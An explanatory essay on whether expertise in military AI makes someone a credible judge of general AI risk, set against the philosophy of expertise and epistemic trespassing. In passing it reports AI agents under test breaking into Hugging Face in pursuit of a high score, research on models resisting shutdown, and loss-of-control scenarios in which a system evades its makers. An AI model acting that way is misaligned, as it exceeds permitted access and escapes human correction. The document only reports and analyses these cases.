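# Does expertise in military AI make someone a credible judge of AI risk in general?

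## Military AI, general AI risk and the people who speak about both

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks such as finding targets, sorting intelligence, supporting commanders and steering weapons. General AI risk is the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. In 2025 and 2026, several people known for their work on military AI spoke publicly about the general danger. A retired general endorsed a book that predicts human extinction, while doubting the prediction. A Pentagon official called the fear of extinction part of a "doom loop". Executives who sell AI to the armed forces disagreed with each other about the danger. Journalists mention the speaker's job when they report such statements, which encourages audiences to give the statements extra weight. How much extra weight they deserve depends on what the speakers know, how much of that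 knowledge applies to general AI risk, and what else might explain their opinions.

### What counts as military AI

Engineers build a narrow AI system for one task or a few related ones. For example, a program that recognises vehicles in drone video can mark a lorry on a screen but can do little else. A general-purpose system can do many tasks that nobody built it specifically to do. A familiar example is ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, which can draft a letter, write computer code or summarise an intelligence file on request. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce more text.

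Military AI cuts across that division, because "military" describes who uses a system, not how it is designed. Thubron's *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide* describes Lattice, the weapons company Anduril's command-and-control platform, which ties together drones, ground vehicles and sensor towers. Military AI now includes chatbots too. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would offer ChatGPT through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for roughly 3 million military and civilian staff, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. An "expert in military AI" may therefore have worked on image recognition for a decade without ever training a language model, or may have bought chatbots for headquarters staff without building any AI.

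The gravest warnings concern superintelligence, which a petition quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* describes as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Nobody has built such a system, so every expert on the subject, military or civilian, is reasoning from present systems to future ones.

### Four kinds of risk

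Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorts the routes to catastrophe into those where people turn very powerful AI into a weapon and those where they lose control of it. A finer division that also separates out accidents and wars between states works better for judging defence figures, because those are the dangers they are most likely to have met in their own work.

An AI accident is unintended harm that results when an AI system fails at a task people gave it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told reporters in a story carried by The Western Journal that a single "hallucination", a confident false output, could set off friendly fire or even nuclear conflict. Smaller accidents have already killed people. Pentagon investigators named overreliance on the AI-enabled Maven Smart System among the causes of a 2026 strike on an Iranian primary school.

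In misuse, by contrast, the system does what its user wants, but the user wants to do harm. The standard worries are that a chatbot could help a small group make a biological or chemical weapon, and that hackers could use AI to break into systems faster than defenders can repair them.

Conflict between states becomes an AI risk when AI causes a war or makes one worse. In spring 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces came close to boarding it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the technology world failed to notice this real threat because it was too busy with imaginary doomsdays.

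Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It can happen without a malicious user or an ordinary malfunction, if a very capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend and plans well enough to get around their attempts to stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, argues that developers cannot reliably control today's systems and that the next ones will be smarter and harder to understand. Alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

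These dangers overlap. The false report about the Chinese ship was an accident that nearly led to a conflict, and a race between states could push developers to skip the checks that guard against loss of control. It is still important to distinguish the dangers, because someone may know one well and another only from news reports. Their claim that "AI is under control" may then be sound for the danger they know but have little behind it for the other.

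### A general's two statements

Jack Shanahan has a stronger claim than most to being an expert in military AI. He is a retired three-star US Air Force general and was the first director of the Joint AI Center, the Pentagon office that coordinated the adoption of AI across the armed forces. In 2025 he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

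The endorsement is more guarded than its place on a book's publicity page suggests. *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prints the full text, in which Shanahan calls himself "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction". He admits that this "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part", and says the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore each quote part of the endorsement accurately in support of their own view. People also dispute what an endorsement proves.

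Other national-security figures quoted on the same page differed in their views of the book. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on nuclear policy in the Obama White House, found its case for predicting annihilation compelling. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said readers could benefit from the book without agreeing with its prediction. The page cannot show how national-security professionals in general divide, because MIRI chose whom to approach and what to print. *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* also reports that many officials praised the book privately but declined to comment publicly.

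Shanahan's other statement, from February 2026, concerns something much closer to his old job. The Pentagon was then quarrelling with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over limits on the military use of its systems. Shanahan wrote on LinkedIn that nobody should consider any large language model, in its current form, for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". Marcus reprinted the post with Shanahan's permission in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. The claim is about accidents, because it concerns whether a known component is reliable enough for a known use. Shanahan makes it without the reservations he attaches to his view on extinction. He seems to be separating what he is competent to judge from what he is not, which few of the other speakers do.

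### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In the thread, quoted in Townhall's *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (2026), he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The post had more than 150 million views within days.

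Coxon worked in pretraining, the stage at which a language model acquires its basic abilities from data. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) describes him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models, and says he moved from training models to researching their safety only a week before he left. He therefore knows at first hand how companies make these systems, but knows much less about research on how to control them. His most repeated sentence is also a report of what his colleagues believe. Three years inside two laboratories made him a good witness to their beliefs, but that experience does not establish whether they are right.

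Coxon had less to gain than most people in the dispute. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which seems to conflict with the thread's charge that neither company was acting responsibly. The two claims are consistent only if the race itself is irresponsible. That appears to be his view, since he told Mills that a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners".

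Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him publicly. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His estimate concerns future systems, and he called the danger from current models "low", as NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Explains Why AI Is Bigger Threat Than Nukes* (2026) notes. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk as high as 70 per cent if governments and companies do nothing to regulate or slow the work, The Free Press Journal reported. A range from just above 10 to 70 per cent among people with similar jobs suggests that these figures are personal judgements rather than measurements.

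### The replies from defence

Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer and top research and engineering official, answered first. He was previously a senior executive at Uber. At a defence industry conference in Washington on 10 September, he described a "doom loop" that ran from mass unemployment to the destruction of humanity, and spoke of "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". He said the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms, according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. In these remarks he explained why people might be frightened, but did not address whether a superintelligent system would stay under control.

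Michael also had a dispute with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer. He had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with the company over safeguards on military use. When the talks collapsed, the department declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. This doesn't make Michael wrong, and Coxon was hardly speaking for Anthropic by then. But a listener has to consider how far Michael's comments reflect what he learned about extinction risk by running military AI programmes, and how far they reflect his department's legal dispute with Anthropic.

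Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, told reporters in Taipei later that month that he was no AI doomer and did not believe the scenarios of extinction or collapse at all, according to UDN's *人工智慧導致人類毀滅？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. His reasons were that he had seen no sign of a problem people could not control, and that AI companies had too strong a profit motive to let the technology go wrong. He was afraid of people with bad intentions and merely adequate AI, such as someone designing a biological weapon, terrorists planning a better attack, or rulers oppressing their own populations.

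Luckey is alarmed about misuse but not worried about loss of control. He was still warning about misuse in November, when he told a New York audience that AI tools were giving hackers an advantage over ageing American networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Palmer Luckey Warns AI Hackers Are Outrunning US Defences*. His work is plainly relevant to that subject, because a weapons maker has to think about what an enemy will do with a technology. But his argument about profit is an economic one, which building drones does not equip anyone to settle. Coxon draws the opposite conclusion from the same market, that the companies will skip steps because they want to win.

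Shyam Sankar, who has argued his case the longest, is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and targeting software to armed forces. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he was highly sceptical that AI threatened human existence and described pessimism as a way for AI companies to raise money, according to La Razón's *Shyam Sankar, CTO de Palantir, dice que el pánico por la IA*. He returned to the subject on Fox News after Coxon's resignation, as Bolt (2026) reported in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy*.

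Sankar made his fullest statement in a television interview on 11 October, recorded in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He said Americans would be right to panic if they took Coxon for a technically informed person giving a "scientific critique". But he called it a "theological critique" and traced it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible cause of extinction. Sankar thus accepts that a real expert's alarm should alarm the public, but denies that Coxon's alarm comes from expertise. He also credited Coxon with the 10 per cent estimate, which was Hubinger's. The mistake matters to his argument because Hubinger works daily on the technical problem in question.

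Sankar told CBS that humans are in control of AI and that it differs from earlier technology in degree, not in kind. He himself brought up the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Even there, he said, the models "did not do anything they were not instructed to do", because their makers had asked for a high score and set no limits on how to get it. He called that a defective product. Someone worried about loss of control could accept his whole description of the break-in and call it an example of the problem.

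Sankar argued in Fox News' *Palantir's Shyam Sankar* that the public listens too much to a technology's inventors and too little to its users. He gave the example of Galileo, who did not invent the telescope but made the discoveries with it. The argument favours people in Sankar's position, since by his own account Palantir makes no AI models and specialises in putting other companies' models to work. It is reasonable for questions about jobs or productivity, but weaker for questions about superintelligence, which has no users yet.

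The press sometimes presents comments about military AI as views on AI risk in general. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, opened with Coxon's warning about human extinction and then said that Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the defence company Epirus, had "taken a different tack". Hiatt's quoted remarks are about shooting down drones and whether troops will trust the weapon that does it. "It's not science fiction" was a comment on that work, but the article made it read as a reply to Coxon's warning.

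### An alarm from the same trade

People who sell AI to the military can still warn that AI is dangerous, as Tyler Saltsman does. He is co-founder and chief executive of EdgeRunner AI, which makes small language models for military tasks that run on local machines without an internet connection. In the interview that The Western Journal published, he said superintelligence would be "more dangerous than nuclear weapons, full stop", and he disagreed with the companies working towards it. Coxon had made the same comparison, on the grounds that people know how to control nuclear weapons but do not yet know how to control AI.

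Saltsman has a commercial interest as well. In the same interview he argued that large general-purpose models are poorly suited to some military work because they "don't think military", and he recommended smaller, specialised ones of the kind his company, EdgeRunner, sells. EdgeRunner benefits from distrust of the big laboratories, while Palantir and Anduril benefit from confidence in AI. All three positions fit what the companies sell, which is a reason to be careful with each of them, though it does not show that any of the three speakers is insincere.

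Some of the disagreement among these men is only apparent. Saltsman says what superintelligence would be like if someone built it, and Shanahan says where he thinks development is heading, so both could be right. On weapons, Luckey holds that life-and-death decisions should use the best technology available, including AI, while Shanahan rules out current language models. Those views are compatible if language models are not the best technology for the job. Other disagreements are real. Luckey does not believe the extinction scenarios at all, while Shanahan does not reject them entirely. Saltsman objects to the pursuit of superintelligence, while Michael would leave its dangers largely to markets and cooperation. Work in military AI therefore cannot be enough by itself to make an opinion on these questions credible, because a listener would then have to believe people who contradict one another.

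### The inference behind the credential

When a broadcaster introduces a guest as a Pentagon technology chief and then asks about human extinction, the audience is invited to reason roughly as follows:

1. The speaker is expert in military AI.
2. That expertise bears on the general claim about AI risk.
3. The statement reflects that expertise and not an interest.
4. No better-placed judge disagrees.

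If all four premises hold, the listener has a reason to move towards the speaker's view because of who the speaker is. The same argument applies to Saltsman's alarm and Luckey's reassurance, and to Hubinger if "AI safety" replaces "military AI". If any premise is false, the speaker's credential no longer supports the statement. The statement may still be true, but the listener has to judge it by whatever reasons the speaker gave.

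Shanahan, Michael, Luckey and Sankar have different skills, which complicates the premise of expertise, even though it looks the easiest to grant. Shanahan ran an AI organisation, Michael buys and promotes the technology, Luckey founded a firm that builds weapons around it, and Sankar's company installs models that others make. The relevance of one person's expertise also varies between remarks, as it does between Luckey's comments on hostile users and his comments on runaway machines.

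The speakers themselves most readily challenge credibility on grounds of self-interest. Sankar has accused AI companies of selling doom to investors, and Coxon insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Luckey, asked in November about his part in a Pentagon study of future warfare, accepted that the suspicion applied to him. RedState's *Tech Icon Palmer Luckey Takes Down NYTimes Columnist and Media Bias* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Palmer makes weapons. Maybe we should keep that in mind." He added that having a stake was no reason to exclude people from the discussion.

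The last premise requires a way to tell who is better placed to judge, and the parties disagree about what that test should be. Hubinger's job is to study how to control advanced AI, and he thinks extinction is a serious possibility. Several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly backed the extinction warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Sankar thinks much of that profession has been captured by a creed. Researchers outside the companies are also split. CBS News quoted Max Tegmark of MIT, who put the chance of losing control well above 50 per cent if an unrestrained race continues for a few decades, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thought AI was nowhere near general human ability.

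## What an expert is, and when an expert is outside the field

The argument from a credential begins by calling the speaker an expert. Philosophers and sociologists have tried to define that word. Under their definitions, the people journalists quoted on AI in 2025 and 2026 are experts in quite different things.

### Knowledge, reputation and office

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) says that an expert on a subject holds more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. An expert must also have a substantial number of true beliefs, because on a subject where nearly everybody is badly wrong, someone who is slightly less wrong still knows very little. Finally, an expert needs the skill to apply this knowledge to new questions. An engineer who has memorised the manual of a vehicle-recognition program has some of the knowledge. If she can also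 predict how the program will behave once the enemy paints its lorries a different colour, she has the skill as well.

Critics think the definition lets in too many people. *What do experts know* points out that anyone who has taken college chemistry knows more chemistry than most people but may not be an expert. Goldman partly answers this objection by requiring experts to have a substantial body of true beliefs, though he admits that the threshold is vague. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* raises the deeper problem that, if experts are the people who know the truth, only someone who already knows it can identify them.

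That difficulty is severe for general AI risk, because nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence against what happened. Goldman offers a partial solution by separating a field's primary questions, the ones its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what leading researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both, while an expert in the weak sense knows only the evidence and the debate. People can demonstrate strong expertise on whether a language model can reliably control a weapon today, because they can run trials. For now, nobody can demonstrate more than weak expertise on whether advanced AI will destroy humanity. Shanahan's remark about autonomous weapons therefore concerns a question that trials can test, but his doubt about extinction does not.

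Nathan Ballantyne, also a philosopher, uses a more forgiving definition in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). He counts people as experts in a field if they have enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Such experts can still be mistaken, as Isaac Newton was about parts of physics. This definition is easier to apply to open questions because a listener can find out what a speaker has studied and learned to do without first knowing who is right.

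Neither definition includes fame or rank. Goldman uses a separate term, "reputational expert", for someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not the belief is correct. Emil Michael's post at the Pentagon gives him influence over what the department researches and buys, and may give him access to test results and incident reports that outsiders never see. Those would count as evidence in Ballantyne's sense, but only about the department's own systems, and he or his advisers would still need the skill to interpret them.

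### Doing the work and talking about it

Many people in military AI have never built an AI system, but they can still understand the technology. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, devised terms for different kinds of expertise in a technical field. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the field's work. Interactional expertise is knowing the field's language well enough to understand the work and discuss it with practitioners, without being able to do it. Scientists also depend on interactional expertise because, as Collins told Physics World, nobody in a large collaboration has every skill.

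Collins coined the second term after years among physicists who were building detectors for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Collins repeated a disaffected LIGO scientist's argument that work on a 40-metre prototype had not taught the team enough about noise to build four-kilometre detectors with confidence. Barish replied that the remaining step was engineering. Collins could argue a technical point with the project's director, though he could not have built either machine.

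Collins and Evans also conjecture that someone with full interactional expertise could pass for a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They doubted this, and in 2007 they began question-and-answer tests with blind people, who know the visual world largely through talk, to find where the conjecture failed. To their surprise, they did not find such a point. But they think this kind of fluency takes immersion and would fade without contact with practitioners. By that standard, a few briefings from software suppliers would not qualify anyone. They also warn against an "interactional expertise lite", which people invoke to claim a say in technical debates without showing that they understand the subject.

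Referred expertise is judgement gained in one field and applied to another. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) divides it into two kinds. In "technical referred expertise", a specialist applies technical knowledge to a new field, and this works only if the specialist has at least interactional expertise there. "Referred discrimination" is a manager's practised judgement of people. A manager who has spent years with scientists knows that the champions of a method often insist that rival methods will fail and that their own is simple and ready to use. The manager knows when to discount such claims, and can do so in a new field without understanding its technical content.

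An earlier reviewer in Physics World complained that Collins and Evans had left referred expertise undeveloped. The reviewer thought a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could talk fluently about them, because the physicist has practice with mathematics, instruments and data. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has trained image-recognition networks might judge a claim about language models better than a well-read strategist. That depends on how well such skills carry over, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

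### Six jobs in military AI

These distinctions separate jobs that a news caption tends to run together.

| Role | Work the person can do | What it may add on general AI risk | What it does not supply by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Build and test military systems | Technical referred expertise, given real familiarity with general-purpose models | Knowledge of how commanders and states behave |
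| Operator | Use a system under working conditions | First-hand knowledge of errors, workarounds and misplaced trust | An explanation of why the system fails, or how a different one would |
| Programme director | Run an organisation that develops or adopts AI | Referred discrimination about suppliers and researchers | The ability to test a technical claim personally |
| Company founder | Build a firm and its products | Judgement about what customers and enemies will do with a technology | Knowledge of research on controlling more capable systems |
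| Procurement official | Set requirements and negotiate terms | Knowledge of what suppliers promise and what limits they want | Evidence about systems that nobody yet sells |
| Policy scholar | Analyse doctrine, law and strategy | Interactional expertise in several fields, and command of the debate | Practice in training or testing models |

Operators are easy to underrate. After the Chernobyl disaster, scientists studying radioactive fallout on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, treated the problem as one of isotopes, soil and vegetation. Collins and colleagues think it was really about sheep farming on radioactive pasture, and that the scientists should have involved the farmers. A drone crew or an intelligence analyst may likewise know things about how people work with AI under pressure that laboratory researchers would miss. This lends some support to Sankar's case for listening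 to users.

Few careers fit neatly into one row. Shanahan counts as a programme director because he ran Project Maven, which applied image recognition to drone video, and then the Joint AI Center. His contributory expertise is in bringing AI into armed forces. It bears directly on whether a language model belongs in an autonomous weapon, because he knows what commanders require of a weapon and has seen suppliers' claims tested in real conditions. On extinction, he can offer referred discrimination. He may be good at recognising when an AI company is overselling, and that skill could apply to warnings as well as promises. It would not enable him to judge whether a particular training method gives a model dangerous goals.

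Before Anduril, Luckey founded Oculus, which made virtual-reality headsets, so he has designed hardware as well as run companies. His reassurance in Taipei did not draw on alignment research. He may know more about it than he said, since remarks to reporters are short. But if Collins and Evans are right about the "lite" version, a listener needs some independent reason, beyond his having founded a weapons company, to credit him with that knowledge.

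Michael's title, chief technology officer, sounds technical, but his career has been in business and government, not AI research. He presumably learned in detail from the talks with Anthropic which limits the company wanted. Part of what he says needs no technical expertise. Collins and colleagues separate the technical side of a public decision, where people with relevant knowledge should have a say, from the political side, where citizens and their representatives weigh priorities. An official has every right to speak on how much danger a country should accept for military advantage, because that is a political question. But whether free markets would reduce the danger is a factual question, and his office does not make his answer more likely to be right.

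Paul Scharre is the hardest of the four to place. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, introduced him as a former US Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan and led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. He later became director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, and wrote two books on AI and war. He has worked as a soldier and a policy official, and he appears to have interactional expertise in AI.

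The interview shows the reach and limits of that combination. Scharre argued that autonomous weapons could set off a "flash war" that escalates faster than people can control, much as high-speed trading programs have caused sudden crashes in financial markets. He noted that exchanges can halt trading, but nobody can call a time-out in a war. He then discussed Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false. Scharre thought an automated system would have done what it was programmed to do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that language models seem able to reason about the stakes of such a decision. Her reply moved the discussion from nuclear crises, which Scharre has studied for years, to the behavior of language models, about which a machine-learning researcher would have better evidence.

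### Where one field stops

An expert in one field may speak about another. Ballantyne calls this "epistemic trespassing", where "epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. The makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign. Medical researchers tested his claims and did not find the benefits.

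Ballantyne holds that a set of questions defines a field, and that the set can be much narrower than an academic discipline. On this view, "AI" is too broad to be a single field of expertise. An engineer could know all about whether a program will mistake a bus for a missile launcher, and nothing about whether a system cleverer than its makers would let them switch it off. People in military AI can therefore trespass, by judging questions outside their expertise, even when those questions are about AI.

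Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that, in practice, people become the experts on a subject by belonging to a community whose members accept one another as experts. When such a community lacks the knowledge it claims, he calls this "epistemic squatting". He accuses string theorists of it, along with a school of economists who cited each other's work and won Nobel Prizes for models that bore little resemblance to reality. Chemists can prove their skill by making chemicals do useful things, but Smith doubts that philosophy or religion has any such test. Outsiders sometimes correct the insiders. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks against official health guidance, and by his account the epidemiologists later admitted she was right.

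When Sankar calls the extinction warning "theological", he is in effect accusing AI safety researchers of squatting. They are open to that charge because they cannot settle their largest question by experiment. Defence executives who vouch for each other's realism would be just as open to it. Ballantyne's definition partly avoids the objection because it defines a field by its questions rather than by a professional group, but the objection still applies to a listener who uses the definition by checking job titles.

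There is also no reliable judge of who counts as an expert. The scientists in Cumbria misjudged whose knowledge was relevant, and Collins and colleagues cite the dispute over the MMR vaccine as a case in which lay people and politicians misjudged it too. They would give the decision to practitioners from the field together with social scientists who study expertise. Nobody has convened such a panel to decide who may speak on AI and extinction, so each newsroom decides for itself.

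### A question that needs several fields

Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it well requires evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Free will became such a question after neuroscientists and psychologists began to study conscious choice, which philosophers had treated as a matter for conceptual analysis.

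General AI risk fits the description. Take loss of control alone, and suppose for simplicity that a catastrophe by this route requires three things: someone builds a system far more capable than people (A), the system pursues goals its makers did not intend (B), and people fail to stop it (C). The probability of the whole route is then

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Machine-learning researchers have the most to say about A and B, although the timing of A also depends on money, chips and politics. C depends on computer security, how governments and armed forces behave, and what an AI could do in the physical world. Philosophers have offered reasons why a capable system might pursue unintended goals, and ask how bad different outcomes would be.

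The formula limits what a specialist in one step can establish about a single route. They can show that the route is unlikely if their own step is unlikely, but a high estimate needs support at every step. Suppose an alignment researcher shows that B is 90 per cent likely. The route as a whole could still be improbable, because A or C might be. But if a strategist could show that C has at most a 5 per cent chance, the whole route would also have at most a 5 per cent chance, whatever the chances of A and B.

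However, AI could also lead to catastrophe by other routes, such as misuse or war, so the total risk is at least as large as the risk from the most likely route. Someone who reassures the public about AI in general therefore has to give reasons for thinking every route is unlikely, which again takes knowledge of several fields. Luckey, for instance, needs a reason from biology, not from building drones, to think that the AI-designed biological weapon he fears would stop short of extinction.

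AI safety researchers are in the same position. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction includes C, and his work on alignment does not make him an authority on how armies and governments would respond. Williams did better in one respect, because he made his estimate conditional on governments and companies doing nothing. Ballantyne allows experts to hedge this way, by saying what would follow if another field established something. But the conditional estimate still covers more than machine learning. According to an abstract from the University of Queensland, people skilled at machine learning have already made mistakes in other fields, including medical trials.

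Some fields matter more than others to a hybridized question. Ballantyne requires enough evidence and skill from each relevant field but does not say how to weigh one field against another. For loss of control, much depends on whether training produces unintended goals, and few jobs in military AI teach people to judge that. On war between states, a strategist may well know more than an alignment researcher. The types of expertise that Collins and Evans describe do not settle the weighting either. A reviewer in American Scientist objected that their scheme works when one specialty is plainly the relevant one, but less well when many specialties contend.

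### What trespassers lack and why they miss it

Ballantyne distinguishes three kinds of trespassers, or experts who judge questions outside their field. Some lack both the evidence and the skills of the other field. Others lack only the evidence, such as a military engineer who understands neural networks but has never read the research on whether models resist shutdown. The third kind lacks only the skills, such as a strategist who has read all of that research but cannot tell a sound experiment from a weak one.

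Ballantyne claims that trespassers who realise they have answered a hybridized question from one field have learned something about how they reached their belief, and that this gives them a reason to hold it less firmly, even though it may be true. He considers the objection that missing some evidence is not always a failing. A mechanic with two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, for example, can sensibly run only the quick one. Ballantyne replies that the mechanic has good reason to trust the quick test alone, whereas somebody who knows that a question needs several fields has no such reason to trust one of them.

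Many trespassers never realise this. Ballantyne cites the Dunning–Kruger effect: the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that people who know little about a subject tend to overestimate how well they are doing. People need the same knowledge to recognise good answers as to produce them. Psychologists still argue over how much of this pattern is a statistical artefact, and Shanahan's guarded endorsement shows that a defence expert can notice the limits of their expertise. Reporters make this harder because they tend to ask well-known people for opinions on everything.

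Ballantyne allows that an expert may have a good defence for staying confident, and he examines three.

One defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne uses it himself against astrology, and Sankar relies on something like it when he treats the extinction warning as a creed. Ballantyne thinks this defence takes considerable work, including hearing the replies of the field's apparent experts, because it is easy to dismiss a field from a distance. A LessWrong post, *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, argues that even the astrology case won't convince anyone who doesn't already think astrology is empty, and that the same move would let a psychologist explain away religion or critical theory. Sankar would at least have to address the experiments that alignment researchers run on existing models, which he cannot dismiss as theology.

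Another defence is that the expert's own field settles the matter. Ballantyne replies that anyone who believes this should explain why informed people are still arguing. Luckey reports that he has seen no problem people could not control, but this is evidence about existing systems and settles little about systems that nobody has built. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book title leaves no room for doubt, should also explain why researchers who know their argument well, including Hubinger, give estimates far below certainty.

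The third defence, which Ballantyne expects to be among the most common, is that the expert's skills carry over to the new field. He finds reasons to doubt this in psychologists' experiments on such transfer. He adds that trespassers usually have no track record in the new field, like a classical pianist who says he can play bebop but has not yet tried. They also lack the background knowledge that makes general habits of thought useful, since nobody can "consider both sides" of a dispute without knowing what the sides are. Even if the skills did carry over, the expert would still lack the new field's evidence.

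### Neighbours instead of trespassers

"Trespass" may be too harsh a word if nearly everyone who answers a hybridized question does it. Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions. He doesn't object to experts who investigate another field without holding confident opinions about it. He would also accept experts who learn the second field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when he studied the neuroscience of free will, or who work with someone from that field who can test their answers. He compares this collaboration to an easement, the legal right to cross another person's land.

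The philosopher Jamie Watson thinks it is a mistake to compare fields of expertise with private land. Fields overlap, and some lie wholly inside others, so competence in one often brings some competence in another. For example, a haematologist in charge of a patient may overrule an oncologist's recommendation of a bone-marrow transplant because the patient cannot get the nutrition the transplant requires. An estate agent who has watched hundreds of mortgages go through may spot a mistake in the lender's documents. Neither has done anything suspicious by judging a matter in another field. Watson measures a speaker's authority by how much the two fields overlap on the particular problem and by whether the speakers are working on a shared project.

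This is a fairer test for defence figures than a rule against leaving one's field, but it still has limits. In Watson's example, a hospital lawyer who helps to write the policy on brain death may speak about how doctors should determine it, but she would be trespassing if she commented on ventilator settings. A programme director who says that tired operators will trust a machine too much is discussing a problem that military AI and general AI risk share, but the same director would be closer to trespassing if they said that superintelligence would never deceive its makers.

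The requirement of a shared project also doesn't fit the public dispute well. Colleagues on a hospital ward or a building site correct each other because they have to finish the same job. In September 2026, most of the argument about extinction took place in the press, at conferences and on X, where people could keep speaking without answering objections from the other field.

### What an expert owes the listener

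Joshua DiPaolo, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, argues that lack of evidence cannot fully explain what is wrong with trespassing by experts, because an ill-informed person with no expertise lacks evidence too (DiPaolo 2022). He says an account of trespassing should also explain how the trespassers' expertise contributes to the wrong, and should cover experts who never admit that they have left their field.

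According to DiPaolo, novices are vulnerable because they usually cannot check what experts tell them and have to rely on experts to speak from knowledge. Experts therefore have a duty not to give opinions on matters outside their expertise when novices could easily mistake those opinions for expert ones. DiPaolo has in mind people such as the physicist Frederick Seitz, who disputed the findings of climate scientists. A general who tells friends over dinner that AI will never threaten humanity does not abuse their trust, even if he is wrong, but he may abuse viewers' trust if he says it on television under a caption that gives his rank.

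An obvious remedy is for speakers to say where their expertise ends. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, quotes the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts should qualify testimony outside their field when listeners are likely to take it for expert testimony. Shanahan's endorsement nearly meets this guideline. Satta argues that a disclaimer is not enough in court, where expert witnesses must stay within their field. A news interview falls somewhere between casual conversation and court testimony, and an editor can cut the speaker's disclaimer but still mention their rank.

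Scientists who accept the guideline still find it hard to follow. *Advocacy* reports interviews with 47 climate scientists, one of whom objected to people who "fluidly move across boundaries" without declaring where their expertise lies. Yet the interviewees had trouble saying where one area of expertise ends and the next begins. Some thought scientific training lets a person speak about neighbouring fields with more authority than a layperson but less than a specialist.

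DiPaolo's account explains why a speaker may deserve blame, but it doesn't settle whether the speaker is right. An official who uses the Pentagon's authority to dismiss the risk of extinction could be abusing the public's trust and still be right. A listener who concludes that the official should have kept quiet therefore hasn't yet learned anything about the risk itself.

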